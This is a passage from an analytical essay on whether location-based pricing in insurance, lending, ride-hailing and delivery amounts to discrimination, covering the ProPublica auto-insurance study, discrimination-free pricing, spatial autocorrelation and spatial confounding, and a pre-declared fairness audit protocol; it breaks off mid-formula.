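Saxena and colleagues base their case for protecting residence in the United States on immutability, and they borrow their definitions of the term from other areas of law. One comes from *In re Acosta* (1985), an immigration appeals board decision about who qualifies as a refugee. Another comes from a judge's separate opinion in *Watkins v. U.S. Army* (1989), a case about a gay soldier. They also cite the Supreme Court's 2020 *Bostock* judgment as expanding the idea, but the Court based that decision on the word "sex" in the employment statute, not on whether people can change their sexual orientation.

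US statutes don't require a protected characteristic to be immutable either. Credit law, for example, protects marital status, which people often change. Courts can't add residence to a statute just because moving is hard, so legislators would have to add it, as they did in France.

The argument is convincing for families with housing vouchers whom landlords turn away. It doesn't cover a well-paid family in East that could move to West, so a lender would have to judge which applicants are able to move. It would also leave out many better-off Black families in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, who have a claim because of race whether or not they could move. The argument may also extend further than Saxena and colleagues want, because poor families can't easily change their income or credit history, and a lender that had to ignore those would have little left to judge repayment by.

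Making residence a protected attribute could also block policies that help poor areas. American Banker's *Would using location data in AI-based credit models improve fairness?* gives the example of a lender that normally requires a credit score of 650 for a card but accepts 620 in low-income neighbourhoods. *One threshold doesn't fit all*, from researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, uses credit bureau data to show that separate thresholds for lower-income neighbourhoods can equalise approval rates for equally creditworthy borrowers. This applies equal opportunity to neighbourhoods instead of races, and it requires the lender to use the applicant's address.

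Under the joint rule, this policy is unfair because two people with a score of 630 and the same finances would get different decisions if only one lived in a low-income neighbourhood. The weaker rule would allow it, since that rule only stops a lender from advising a poor family to move. Saxena and colleagues leave room for exceptions, since they want a separate definition for each domain and note that public bodies often use location to promote equity. But private lenders also have duties of this kind. Black and colleagues list the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to serve low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods, as one of the four laws on which US fair-lending regulation rests. A ban on treating places differently would conflict with the Act.

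The French law avoids this conflict by stating that measures favouring residents of certain areas are not discrimination if they aim to promote equal treatment. An American version of the joint rule would need a similar exception, and legislators would have to decide which areas qualify.

Location has also become more important to lenders that want to help disadvantaged borrowers. ECOA allows special purpose credit programmes, which lend on favourable terms to groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. According to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, the CFPB's new rule prohibits or restricts targeting these programmes by race, sex or religion. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026) reports that the CFPB withdrew its guidance on offering them in June. A lender can still choose neighbourhoods by income, but choosing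 them because most residents were Black would risk a disparate treatment claim, as would avoiding them for that reason.

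## The case that location is legitimate information

A lender that relaxes its credit rules in poorer neighbourhoods uses applicants' addresses because they help predict who will repay. Insurers that charge more in some places similarly argue that location helps predict claims. Houses in a river valley flood more often than houses on a hill, car theft is more common in some areas, and congested streets have more collisions. On this view, a price that ignores these differences is unfair.

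Klein (2021), in *Matching Rate to Risk*, makes the argument for a trade association of US insurers. Insurance economists prefer a standard under which a price discriminates unfairly only if it is out of line with the customer's risk. A reckless driver should therefore pay more than a careful one for the same policy, and two drivers who pose the same risk should pay the same. State laws similarly forbid rates that are "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory".

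### What happens when a price ignores place

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 houses in a valley, where floods cost it $900 per house each year, and 1,000 on a hill, where they cost it $100. If it charges everyone the same price, that price must be at least $500 to cover the losses, so each owner on the hill pays $400 towards the valley's losses. If half of the hill's owners cancel their policies, the average cost per remaining house rises to $633. More of them may cancel as the price rises, and if they all do, the price reaches $900. Owners in the valley then pay what they would have paid if the insurer had priced by location, and owners on the hill have no insurance.

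Economists call this adverse selection. Klein adds that high-risk customers have less reason to reduce their risk when others pay for it, and that insurers may leave a state that stops them from charging enough. Insurers may also turn high-risk drivers away, leaving them with the insurer of last resort. If a state bans one factor, insurers put more weight on permitted factors correlated with it.

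The argument is weaker for car insurance, because almost every state requires drivers to buy it. If one pricing rule applies to every insurer, low-risk drivers can't escape it by switching insurers. Klein replies that the purchase is still partly voluntary, since drivers choose how much cover to buy and some drive uninsured. The Missouri Department of Insurance's *Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2018) estimated that 13.7% of vehicles in the state, and 24.3% in the city of St Louis, lacked liability insurance. But premiums in the city are among the highest in the state, and the department linked high prices to the number of uninsured drivers, so pricing by place can also push people out of the market.

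Washington, DC, has long banned pricing car insurance by territory, and insurers still sell it there. The DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (2024) collected data from 23 of them. Klein's own figures put insurers' average return on net worth at 9.2% in the city, compared with 4.1% nationally. But Washington is small and entirely urban, so a ban there suppresses smaller price differences than it would in a state with both cities and farmland.

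Klein also argues that competition protects minority neighbourhoods, because a rival can profitably undercut any insurer that overcharges them. Average returns exceeded 10% in only six states, which suggests that insurers as a whole do not make excess profits. But some base their prices on more than risk. ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* reported in 2017 that Allstate had disclosed using "price optimization" in at least 24 states. Regulators in more than a dozen states have limited the practice because they worry that insurers use it to raise prices for customers who don't shop around. Allstate said that it prices by the likelihood of loss and that state regulators approve its prices.

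### The same driver in two neighbourhoods

If location is only a measure of risk, people in places with equal risk should pay equal prices. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* describes how its journalists tested this for car insurance with the magazine Consumer Reports. They asked every state and Washington, DC, for claims data by ZIP code, and only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied any. They measured each ZIP code's risk as the amount insurers paid out on liability claims per insured car.

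For the price, they used quotes for one invented customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry about 13,000 miles a year. For each company, they fitted one curve relating price to risk in minority ZIP codes and another in the remaining ZIP codes. They compared the two curves over the riskier ZIP codes.

In Illinois, 33 of 34 companies showed the gap, and it was about as wide in safe ZIP codes as in dangerous ones. In Texas, California and Missouri, it appeared only in the riskiest ZIP codes. It exceeded 10% at 9 of 18 companies in Texas and 8 of 21 in California. In Missouri, ProPublica found that 21 of 25 companies had disparities that risk did not seem to justify.

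In Chicago, for example, insurers paid out about $172 per car each year in a mostly minority ZIP code on the West Side and $216 in a largely white one near Wrigley Field. Geico quoted the teacher $409 in the first and $338 in the second, so she would pay 21% more in the area where claims cost 20% less.

Chicago as a whole is a weaker case. Allstate Indemnity's gap was 42% in the Illinois figures but 1.5% within the city, and only eight companies had a gap above 10% there. Part of the reason is a 1972 law that requires each insurer to charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout Chicago. The law also means that the Illinois figures depend heavily on comparisons between the city's minority neighbourhoods and places elsewhere in the state.

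### The industry's reply

In *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017), James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, objected that ProPublica had compared one customer's price with the losses of all her neighbours. In his example, people who drive 10,000 miles a year cost $200 to insure and people who drive 5,000 miles cost $100. Everyone in one ZIP code drives the longer distance, and everyone in a minority ZIP code drives the shorter one. An insurer would correctly charge a 10,000-mile driver $200 in both places. ProPublica's method would compare that price with losses of $200 in the first ZIP code and $100 in the second, so the minority area would appear to pay double.

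The objection is sound, but it explains the results only if drivers in minority ZIP codes drive less, or are otherwise cheaper to insure, than drivers in white ZIP codes with the same average losses. The Missouri Department of Insurance found that insurers classed a larger share of drivers as high-risk in areas with many minority residents. If those classifications are accurate, the mix of drivers would tend to hide overcharging in Missouri. Lower mileage could still outweigh this, but neither side published the mileage data needed to check.

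Lynch's point about policy limits is harder to dismiss. The teacher's policy covers up to $100,000 for each injured person. If most of her neighbours have policies that stop at $25,000, a $60,000 injury caused by one of them adds only $25,000 to the area's recorded losses, but the same injury would cost her insurer the full amount if she caused it. The area's average losses would then understate the cost of insuring her. California adjusts its claims data to a single level of cover, but ProPublica had to use unadjusted data for the other three states, where the disparities were more widespread.

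In a reply that Carrier Management (2017) published, ProPublica and Consumer Reports said the disparities persisted even in affluent minority neighbourhoods. ProPublica got similar results with all 44 of its customer profiles. This shows that the teacher profile was not unusual, but it doesn't answer Lynch's objection, because the method compares each profile with the losses of everyone in the area.

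Another check used Nationwide's own losses, which it had disclosed in a California filing. With those losses, the gap at its Allied subsidiary rose from 14% to 21%. This is good evidence, though for only one company, against the objection that a company's losses may differ from the industry average.

California's insurance department called the study's method flawed but used it to develop its own test. According to ProPublica's *California Regulators Require Auto Insurers To Adjust Rates*, the department made Nationwide and USAA change their rates in September 2017. The problem came from a rule that lets insurers pool sparsely populated ZIP codes, which tend to be whiter. Some pools gave risky ZIP codes a lower risk estimate than the state's own. Part of the gap therefore came from undercharging rural white drivers, rather than from a surcharge on minority neighbourhoods.

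Nationwide denied any connection between its new rates and ProPublica's findings, and the department said it had found no valid legal issues. Consumers Union (2017), the advocacy arm of Consumer Reports, wanted the department to review the companies' past rates as well.

### Comparing premiums with claims

Insurers prefer to compare an area's total premiums with its total claims. The loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims, so it should be lower in minority neighbourhoods if insurers overcharge them. Lynch's slides in *Rating Automobile Insurance* (2021) include figures that appear to be loss ratios, although Lynch doesn't name the measure.

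| Area | Minority neighbourhoods | Other neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 55.0% | 53.8% |
| Rest of Illinois | 57.2% | 58.5% |
| Missouri | 66.0% | 62.6% |
| Texas | 70.2% | 66.0% |

In three of the four areas, minority neighbourhoods received slightly more back per dollar of premium. Lynch also quotes California's regulator, whose corrected model showed that one insurer charged "underserved" areas 25% more but had 40% higher losses there. The model showed that a second insurer charged these areas 25% more and had 27% higher losses.

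The Missouri department reached a similar conclusion about territories, the areas into which insurers divide a state for pricing. Across nine companies with 65% of the market, the multiplier for territory was nearly twice as high in the ZIP codes with the most minority residents as in those with the fewest. But higher multipliers went with higher loss ratios, so the department judged the territories actuarially justified. It added that any method based only on geographic risk would probably produce territories that divide people by race. Lynch's slides also quote a Missouri regulator saying ProPublica "got the analysis entirely wrong".

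Both sides could be right, because a neighbourhood can pay a fair total while its careful drivers pay too much. Suppose half the drivers in each of two ZIP codes are careful and cost their insurer $200 a year, and the other half are careless and cost $600. In the white ZIP code, the insurer charges exactly those amounts. In the minority ZIP code, it gives more weight to the address and less to the driving record, and charges $300 and $500. Both areas pay an average of $400 and have the same loss ratio, but careful drivers in the minority ZIP code pay 50% more than careful drivers in the white one.

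Settling the question requires each company's prices and losses for similar drivers in different places, and insurers have resisted releasing that information. Klein, who supervised studies of insurance redlining for the state regulators' association in the 1990s, had urged the association to request claims data, but it gave in when insurers objected. Without those data, his team could not tell whether higher premiums in minority areas reflected higher risk.

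Klein's later study for the insurers finds that loss ratios tend to be higher in poorer areas, which suggests that insurers don't overcharge poorer drivers. But the pattern doesn't hold in some states, and the data do not identify race.

### A gap without territorial pricing

The DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking's *Report on Market Conduct Examination* comes closer to the necessary data. Insurers supplied premiums and losses for policies with one car and one driver from 2019 to 2021, and the department inferred each driver's race from name and address. Drivers it classed as Black paid an average of $1,031 a year, 1.46 times the $705 paid by those it classed as white. Their losses were 2.38 times as high, so insurers paid out about 1.6 times as much per dollar of premium on Black drivers' policies as on white drivers'.

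By the actuarial standard, then, insurers undercharged Black drivers as a group. But adjusting for age, driving record, claims history and other factors only reduced the difference in premiums from $326 to $271. The department had no data on credit scores or home ownership, which might explain some of the rest. It also found no evidence that Black drivers drive less safely, and proposed studying whether road infrastructure contributes to their higher losses.

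The city forbids pricing by territory, so the $271 gap can't come from a neighbourhood multiplier in the price. A racial gap can remain after one use of location is banned, as Klein's argument about substitute factors would predict. The study can't show how large the gap would have been without the ban, and errors in inferred race could have affected both the premium and loss figures.

The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024) examined the state's largest insurers. The reporters said they had found no evidence that insurers charged more in Black neighbourhoods because of race, and that they could not determine whether insurers' past losses justified the prices.

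### Fares and delivery routes

Ride-hailing and delivery companies argue from the cost of providing a service rather than the risk of a claim. A driver who must travel ten minutes to reach a passenger loses time that the fare has to cover. Higher fares also draw drivers to places that have too few. Delivery costs less per parcel where there are more customers. If a van route costs $300 a day, each parcel costs $3 to deliver when the van carries 100 and $15 when it carries 20.

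Saxena and colleagues cite two studies, one led by Saxena, that found higher ride-hailing prices in Chicago for trips to or from areas with larger non-white populations or more poverty. The other, by Akshat Pandey and Aylin Caliskan, compared prices per mile for about 100 million trips in the city's public records. But short trips cost more per mile if fares include a fixed charge. At $3 plus $1 a mile, a two-mile trip costs $2.50 a mile and a ten-mile trip costs $1.30. Uber replied that correlation is not causation and that land use, the purpose of trips and the time of day might matter.

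The Chicago studies are evidence that residents of different areas pay different prices, which matters to them whatever the reason. They are much weaker evidence that Uber or Lyft charged different prices for comparable trips. Showing that would require comparing trips of the same length at the same time of day, with similar numbers of drivers nearby.

Bloomberg's 2016 analysis of Amazon, by David Ingold and Spencer Soper, compared the ZIP codes eligible for same-day delivery with census data in six cities. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an eligible area. In Boston, Amazon left out the mainly Black neighbourhood of Roxbury but served the surrounding neighbourhoods. Saxena and colleagues note that income alone did not explain the disparities.

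Amazon said that race played no part and that it had started with areas where many people subscribed to Prime, its membership programme. A shortage of subscribers could explain why Amazon left out Roxbury, whereas distance from a warehouse is a poor explanation because Amazon served the surrounding areas. Bloomberg could not test the subscriber explanation because it did not have Amazon's subscriber numbers. Even if the explanation is true, it is circular in the same way as the car-charging example that Flynn and colleagues described, since people have less reason to subscribe where the service is worse. Amazon soon extended same-day delivery to Roxbury, which suggests that serving the area was not too expensive.

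A similar dispute arose in December 2024, when the District of Columbia's attorney general sued Amazon, alleging that it had secretly stopped using its own vans in two mostly Black ZIP codes while still charging Prime members there the full fee. Amazon said it had acted to protect drivers after attacks on them. Such attacks do make a place harder to serve, but the suit concerned deception, so Amazon could have had a good reason for the slower service and still have misled its customers.

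### Mortgages and repayment records

Lenders have reason to consider location because a mortgage is safer when the lender could resell the house for a good price. Despite the ban on redlining, US regulators allow a bank to consider the condition of nearby properties, local services and the need to spread its loans among neighbourhoods.

In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) test whether lenders treat equally risky applicants alike. They combine a confidential version of the federal mortgage register with repayment records, covering 39.3 million loans from 2004 to 2021. Within two years, 8.3% of Black borrowers and 2.3% of white borrowers had defaulted, meaning they fell at least 90 days behind on payments.

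Those averages do not show that lenders favour Black applicants, because default rates can differ even when everyone faces the same cut-off. Suppose lenders reject everyone whose chance of default exceeds 10%. If most approved white borrowers have a 2% chance and most approved Black borrowers have an 8% chance, Black borrowers will default more often. To compare cut-offs, researchers need to look at default rates among the people whom lenders only just approved.

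Elzayn and colleagues looked for people who had submitted nearly identical applications to several lenders and received both an approval and a rejection. The register does not identify applicants, so they matched the applications with an algorithm, and they estimate that over 92% of the matches were correct. Among these borderline applicants, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, so lenders had, if anything, applied a slightly lower standard to Black applicants.

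The same matched applications also support the opposite conclusion. Among people who went on to repay, Black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely than white applicants to have had all their applications approved. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lenders' models may underestimate the default risk of Black applicants, or that lenders may consider things other than default. Either could explain the results at the borderline. Repayment records do not show why someone defaults. The racial gap in defaults widened during the 2007–2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, so economic shocks that hit some groups harder account for part of the gap.

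When Elzayn and colleagues compared applicants with similar finances, the gap in rejection rates shrank as they controlled for more factors, and it shrank again when they added the county. An insurer or lender would say that the county captures real differences between local markets. A critic would answer that controlling for place can hide redlining, a concern Elzayn and colleagues also raise. The lender in West and East, for example, passes any test that compares people only within a district.

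Counties are too large to show whether lenders treat equally risky neighbourhoods alike, because one county can contain both a redlined neighbourhood and a favoured one. The Philadelphia Fed's *Mortgage Fairness Explorer*, an online companion to the study, reports its measures by state and year. The study is strong evidence that the choice of fairness measure matters, but it does not test for unequal treatment of neighbourhoods with the same risk.

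### Pricing by place without pricing by group

In 2022, the actuarial researchers Mathias Lindholm, Ronald Richman, Andreas Tsanakas and Mario Wüthrich proposed "discrimination-free" insurance pricing, a compromise that would let insurers charge for a place's real costs while preventing the address from standing in for race.

Write Y for a customer's claims, X for the features an insurer may use, such as district, and G for the protected group. The insurer first estimates the expected claims for every combination of features and group:

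μ(x, g) = E[Y | X = x, G = g].

An ordinary model that leaves out group charges the average of these costs among people with the same features:

ordinary price(x) = Σ μ(x, g) × Pr(G = g | X = x), summed over the groups g.

The last term lets the address act as a proxy for the group. The discrimination-free price replaces that term with the group's share of all customers:

discrimination-free price(x) = Σ μ(x, g) × Pr(G = g), again summed over g.

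Suppose a city is divided into West and East, with 1,000 drivers in each. In West, 90% of drivers belong to group A, and in East, 90% belong to group B. A driver's expected claims each year are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| West | $400 | $600 |
| East | $500 | $700 |

Living in East adds $100 for either group, perhaps because of a dangerous junction, and belonging to group B adds $200 in either district. The ordinary price is 0.9 × $400 + 0.1 × $600 = $420 in West and 0.1 × $500 + 0.9 × $700 = $680 in East. Living in East itself accounts for only $100 of the $260 difference. The other $160 arises because people in East are more likely to belong to group B.

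Each group makes up half of all drivers, so the discrimination-free price is 0.5 × $400 + 0.5 × $600 = $500 in West and 0.5 × $500 + 0.5 × $700 = $600 in East. The difference between the districts is now $100.

| Pricing rule | West | East | Average for group A | Average for group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary price, without group | $420 | $680 | $446 | $654 |
| Discrimination-free price | $500 | $600 | $510 | $590 |
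| One price for the whole city | $550 | $550 | $550 | $550 |

All three rules raise $1.1 million, enough to cover the expected claims, but this is not guaranteed. If group B's drivers in East cost $800 instead of $700, claims would total $1.19 million, but the discrimination-free prices would raise only $1.15 million. The insurer would have to increase every price by about 3.5%.

The compromise does not produce demographic parity. Group B still pays $80 more on average, because more of its members live near the dangerous junction. The compromise also doesn't satisfy Klein's standard, since a group A driver in West costs the insurer $400 and pays $500. A competitor using ordinary prices could offer everyone in West a policy for $420. The first insurer would keep only East, where drivers cost $680 on average and pay $600. The compromise would therefore have to apply to every insurer in the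 market.

The result also depends on which features the insurer may use. Suppose group B costs more to insure only because its members drive further. Once the insurer uses mileage, group no longer affects expected costs, and the ordinary and discrimination-free prices are the same. Each driver then pays for their own mileage, and the average gap between the groups rises to $280. These prices are discrimination-free under the formula, but someone still has to decide whether mileage is a legitimate factor.

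To set these prices, an insurer needs to know the group of each customer in the records it uses to estimate costs, and each group's share of all customers. It does not need to know a new customer's group, and two people with the same features pay the same price. But US insurers say they don't collect data on race, and every state bars them from using it as a rating factor. Regulators would have to decide whether that ban covers a model that learns from race but does not use a customer's own race to set their price.

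Estimating race from the address alone would not work here, because the insurer would see only that drivers in West cost $420 on average. That average is consistent with costs of $400 for group A and $600 for group B, but also with $420 for both. Adding surnames would help, but would introduce the errors already described. Even with recorded race, the insurer needs members of each group in each place. If no one from group A lived in East, it would have to guess what group A drivers would cost there.

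## Telling legitimate regional differences from discrimination

Drivers in a district with a dangerous junction cost more to insure, and people miss more loan payments in a town whose main employer has closed. An auditor who accepts such differences as legitimate cannot use a test that assumes no regional variation, such as the scan for unusual regions. But discrimination by neighbourhood also produces regional clusters, so the auditor needs a way to distinguish it from legitimate differences.

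### Measuring spatial autocorrelation

The usual measure of spatial autocorrelation is Moran's I, which compares each area with its neighbours:

I = (n / W) × [Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)] / [Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²].

Here n is the number of areas, yᵢ is the value in area i, ȳ is the average over all areas, wᵢⱼ is a weight for how close areas i and j are, and W is the sum of the weights. The simplest weights are 1 for areas that share a border and 0 for the rest. Neighbours raise I when both are above average or both are below it, and lower I when one is above and the other below.

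Suppose a lender approves 70%, 70%, 40% and 40% of applicants in four neighbourhoods along a road. The average is 55%, so the deviations are 15, 15, −15 and −15 points. Multiplying the deviations of adjacent neighbourhoods gives 225, −225 and 225. Each pair counts twice, so the products add up to 450 and the weights to 6. The squared deviations add up to 900, so Moran's I is (4/6) × (450/900) = 0.33. If the rates alternated between 70% and 40%, it would be −1.

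Without spatial autocorrelation, the expected value of Moran's I is −1/(n − 1), which is close to zero on a large map. To judge whether an observed Moran's I is unusually high, analysts shuffle the data among the areas many times and count how often the result is at least as high. Four neighbourhoods are too few for this test to show clustering, because a third of the possible arrangements give a Moran's I of 0.33.

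In Chicago, Jafta and colleagues found spatial clustering in both the minority status of ZIP codes and the average car-insurance premium. Both clustering values were above 0.40, which would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand random shuffles. Segregation and uneven risks could cause both patterns even if no insurer discriminated.

### False alarms from ordinary tests

In the earlier example of 20 neighbourhoods with 100 applicants each, clustering raised the false-alarm rate of an ordinary test from 5% to 42%. The rate is lower if the same 2,000 applicants live in 40 neighbourhoods of 50. As before, the lender is fair, everyone in a neighbourhood belongs to the same group, and the outcomes of any two neighbours have a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because they depend on the same employer.

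If σ² is the variance of one applicant's outcome, the approval rate of 50 independent applicants has a variance of σ²/50. The correlation adds 49 × 0.05 times as much again, because each applicant has 49 neighbours. The total is

(σ²/50) × (1 + 49 × 0.05) = 3.45 × σ²/50.

Statisticians call the factor of 3.45 the design effect. The 2,000 applicants provide only as much information as 2,000/3.45, or about 580, independent ones. A gap of 4.4 points or more, which would be significant under an ordinary test, arises by chance about 29% of the time here. The correct cut-off is 8.1 points.

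Collecting more applicants from the same neighbourhoods makes the ordinary test worse. With 500 applicants in each neighbourhood, the design effect is about 26 and the false-alarm rate about 70%. However many people apply, each neighbourhood provides no more information than 1/0.05 = 20 independent applicants, so all 40 together provide no more than 800 would.

The rate also depends on how segregated the groups are. The next table keeps 50 applicants per neighbourhood and the same correlation, but lets the groups mix. Half the neighbourhoods have a group A majority, and the other half have an equally large group B majority.

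| Index of dissimilarity | False alarms from a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|
| 0 (fully mixed) | 4% |
| 55 (US average for Black and white residents) | 13% |
| 80 (the invented city of West and East) | 22% |
| 100 (fully separate) | 29% |

In a fully mixed neighbourhood, the closure of a large employer affects both groups equally and cancels out of the comparison. *Consequences of ignoring clustering in linear regression* (Ntani, Inskip and colleagues, 2021) examines the same dependence using simulated data like those used in medical research. Ignoring clusters was most misleading when the explanatory variable was continuous, as the share of residents in a protected group is, and when outcomes within a cluster had a correlation of 0.01 or more. For a yes-or-no variable, the error could go in either direction.

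Two unrelated maps can also look strongly related. Kelly, in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, generated pairs of maps of spatially clustered noise and regressed one on the other. Even with modest clustering, the significance levels were wrong by several orders of magnitude. In a later paper with the same title, Conley and Kelly (2024) propose a check that replaces the variable of interest with artificial spatial noise. An auditor could similarly generate artificial maps of group membership, as strongly clustered as the real one, and count how many predict the lender's decisions equally well.

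### Filtering out the map

*Detecting Bias in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Majumdar, Flynn and Mitra, 2021) tries to remove the effect of clustering before testing for bias. It opens with a grid of eight high-income and eight low-income tiles. A company picks six at random, and an auditor calls the choice biased if one kind of tile is more than 1.2 times as likely to be picked as the other. The auditor finds bias 60.84% of the time. If the company has to pick a block of two tiles by three, and the high-income tiles lie side by side, every possible block contains four tiles of one kind and two of the other, so the auditor always finds bias, although the company still picks at random. The auditor's rule is a poor test even without the spatial constraint, since it raises false alarms 61% of the time, but the example shows how a practical constraint on location can look like a preference.

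Their method begins by calculating Moran's I for the outcome and for the protected group. Write I_y and I_a for the two values after standardising them. The statistic

T₁ = min(|I_y|, |I_a|)

is large only if both maps are clustered. A second statistic, T₂ = |(I_y − I_a)² − δ²|, is meant to show whether they are clustered to a similar degree, and a small value counts as evidence that they are. But T₂ is smallest when the two values differ by exactly δ, not when they are equal, so its results are hard to interpret.

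If both maps are clustered, the next step is eigenvector spatial filtering. The method derives a set of standard map patterns from a table of how close the areas are to each other. Some patterns are broad, such as high values in the north and low values in the south, and others vary from one block to the next. An analyst finds the combination of patterns that best fits the outcome, subtracts it and keeps the remainder. Analysts typically use the patterns with the highest Moran's I, according to *Spatial Confounding* (Pim, Prates and Carvalho, 2026). Majumdar and colleagues use a statistical penalty to discard the patterns that explain little. They repeat the process for group membership and then test whether the two remainders are related.

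In simulations for 2,080 census block groups in Chicago, when the outcome and the group variable were clustered but unrelated, ordinary tests found a relationship more than 5% of the time. Filtering brought the rate below 5%. When the outcome really depended on the group variable, the tests detected this as often after filtering as before. However, the simulated group variable included independent noise in every block group, so plenty of local variation remained after filtering, whereas real segregation can be much smoother.

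The real-data test used Chicago's bikeshare stations, which are scarce in the areas with the highest shares of Black residents. The table gives p-values for the relationship between each pair of census tract features.

| Pair | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Black residents and number of stations | 0.007 | 0.27 |
| Median income and number of stations | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.999 |
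| Share of Black residents and median income | 5.8 × 10⁻¹²⁹ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

Majumdar and colleagues go too far in concluding that spatial autocorrelation fully accounts for the relationship between stations and either race or income, because the broad patterns that the filter removes include segregation itself. If the operator had deliberately avoided the South and West Sides because of who lives there, the filter would have removed most of the evidence. Similarly, the lender in West and East shows no racial gap once an analyst subtracts the difference between the districts, whatever the lender's reasons for that difference.

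### One map, several explanations

Statisticians call this problem spatial confounding, meaning bias from an unmeasured factor that varies across the map. Pim and colleagues describe it with the model

Y(s) = β₀ + β X(s) + Z(s) + ε(s),

where Y(s) is the outcome at place s, X(s) is the feature of interest, Z(s) is everything unmeasured that varies by place, and ε(s) is random error. In an audit, X could be group B's share of the residents and Z the strength of the local job market. The auditor wants to know β, the effect of group B's share on approvals, but sees only the combined effect of X and Z.

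In the invented city, group B makes up 10% of West and 90% of East, and the approval rate is 30 percentage points lower in East. At least four explanations could account for the lower rate.

| Explanation | Effect of group B's share | Effect of the job market | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender penalises group B's neighbourhoods | −30 points | 0 | −30 points |
| East has a weaker job market | 0 | −30 points | −30 points |
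| The lender penalises group B's neighbourhoods, but East has a stronger job market | −40 points | +10 points | −30 points |
| The lender favours group B's neighbourhoods, but East has a much weaker job market | +20 points | −50 points | −30 points |

A million applicants would measure the 30 points more precisely and still fit all four explanations.

Comparing nearby places may help. Job markets usually extend over a whole town, but the racial mix can change within a few streets, so adjacent streets with different residents and the same job market give a cleaner comparison. Paciorek (2010) developed this idea formally in *The Importance of Scale for Spatial-Confounding Bias and Precision*. The comparison fails when an unmeasured factor also changes from street to street. Existing methods generally fail in that case, according to *Robust Spatial Confounding Adjustment via Basis Voting* (2025),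 and the standard spatial corrections can be worse than no correction.

Huang's *The Spatial Confounding Endgame* (2026) proved a stronger result for data on a regular grid of fixed size. If nobody knows how the unmeasured factor varies, every value of β, positive or negative, fits the data equally well, for any statistical method and any size of region. Finer data can help only if the unmeasured factor fades out at fine scales, and spatial data cannot show whether it does. Huang also proved that estimates from filtering with a fixed number of patterns never converge to the true effect, however fine the data become. The proof does not strictly cover census tracts, which are not a regular grid, but it gives no reason to expect the problem to be easier there.

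Solving this problem requires stronger assumptions or other evidence. *Identifiability of Treatment Effects with Unobserved Spatially Varying Confounders* (2026) shows that β can be recovered if the researcher assumes a particular form for the link between the group and the unmeasured factor. Huang lists changes over time as one kind of outside information that can help. An auditor with access to the lender's model can also change the address on an application and see how the score changes. This test shows how the address affects the score, but not whether the reason for the effect is legitimate.

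Even an auditor who ignores the problem makes a choice about it by picking a method. Filtering attributes all the variation that group and place share to place, so the lender in West and East passes. Restricted spatial regression, another method that Pim and colleagues review, attributes all of it to the group. The lender is then held responsible for all 30 points, with a margin of error that critics of the method consider too small.

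### Declaring a fair world in advance

*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (November 2026) proposes making this choice openly and before anyone looks at the decisions, and sets out a six-step audit.

| Step | What happens | Who decides | Mistake it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declare which features make people comparable | Regulator, with experts and affected people | Comparing people who differ in legitimate ways |
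| 2 | Declare how much regional variation a fair system may show | Regulator | Mistaking legitimate clusters for discrimination, or the reverse |
| 3 | Map the protected group and the comparison features without using the decisions | Auditor | Letting the decisions influence the yardstick |
| 4 | Measure the disparity and its uncertainty | Auditor | Treating an uncertain score as exact |
| 5 | Compare the score with what a fair system would produce in the same population | Auditor | Borrowing a threshold from elsewhere |
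| 6 | Report the verdict with the declarations behind it | Auditor | Giving a verdict that nobody can check |

The fair-world model in step 2 is a statistical description of what a fair system's decisions would look like. Write pᵢ for person i's chance of rejection in a fair system. The model is

ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = γ₀ + γ·fᵢ + Sᵣ(sᵢ),

where fᵢ holds the person's comparison features and Sᵣ(sᵢ) is the height of a smooth surface at the person's address. The surface is a sum of bumps centred on an r × r grid of points, and it represents regional differences that the regulator accepts as legitimate. In a city 10 kilometres across, r = 2 puts the points 10 kilometres apart and allows only citywide trends. With r = 6 they are 2 kilometres apart, and the surface can follow individual neighbourhoods. The model contains neither the race of the applicant nor the racial mix of the area.

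In step 5 the auditor fits this model to the actual decisions, uses it to simulate 499 sets of random decisions and calculates a disparity score for each. The audit flags the system if its real score is among the highest 5%. If the regulator allows no regional variation, any legitimate cluster counts against the system. If the regulator allows too much, the surface can reproduce discrimination along with legitimate differences. The regulator has to declare r before seeing the decisions, as with the analysis plan of a clinical trial, because choosing it afterward could produce almost any verdict.

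### How B-Fair scores a system

The protocol works with any measure of disparity, but its designers use B-Fair, which they developed in a companion paper. B-Fair first splits each comparison feature, such as income, into a citywide average, a component that varies smoothly with the address, and a personal remainder. It keeps only the remainder. Someone who earns $10,000 more than is typical for their area has a remainder of +$10,000, wherever they live.

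Next, B-Fair links each person to the 20 others with the most similar remainders. A linked pair gets the weight

wᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2h²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between their remainders and h is the median distance over all linked pairs. Identical people get a weight of 1, and a pair at the median distance gets 0.61. B-Fair also estimates cᵢ, the probability that someone living at person i's address belongs to the protected group. The score is

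T = Σ wᵢⱼ |cᵢ − cⱼ| Δᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ,

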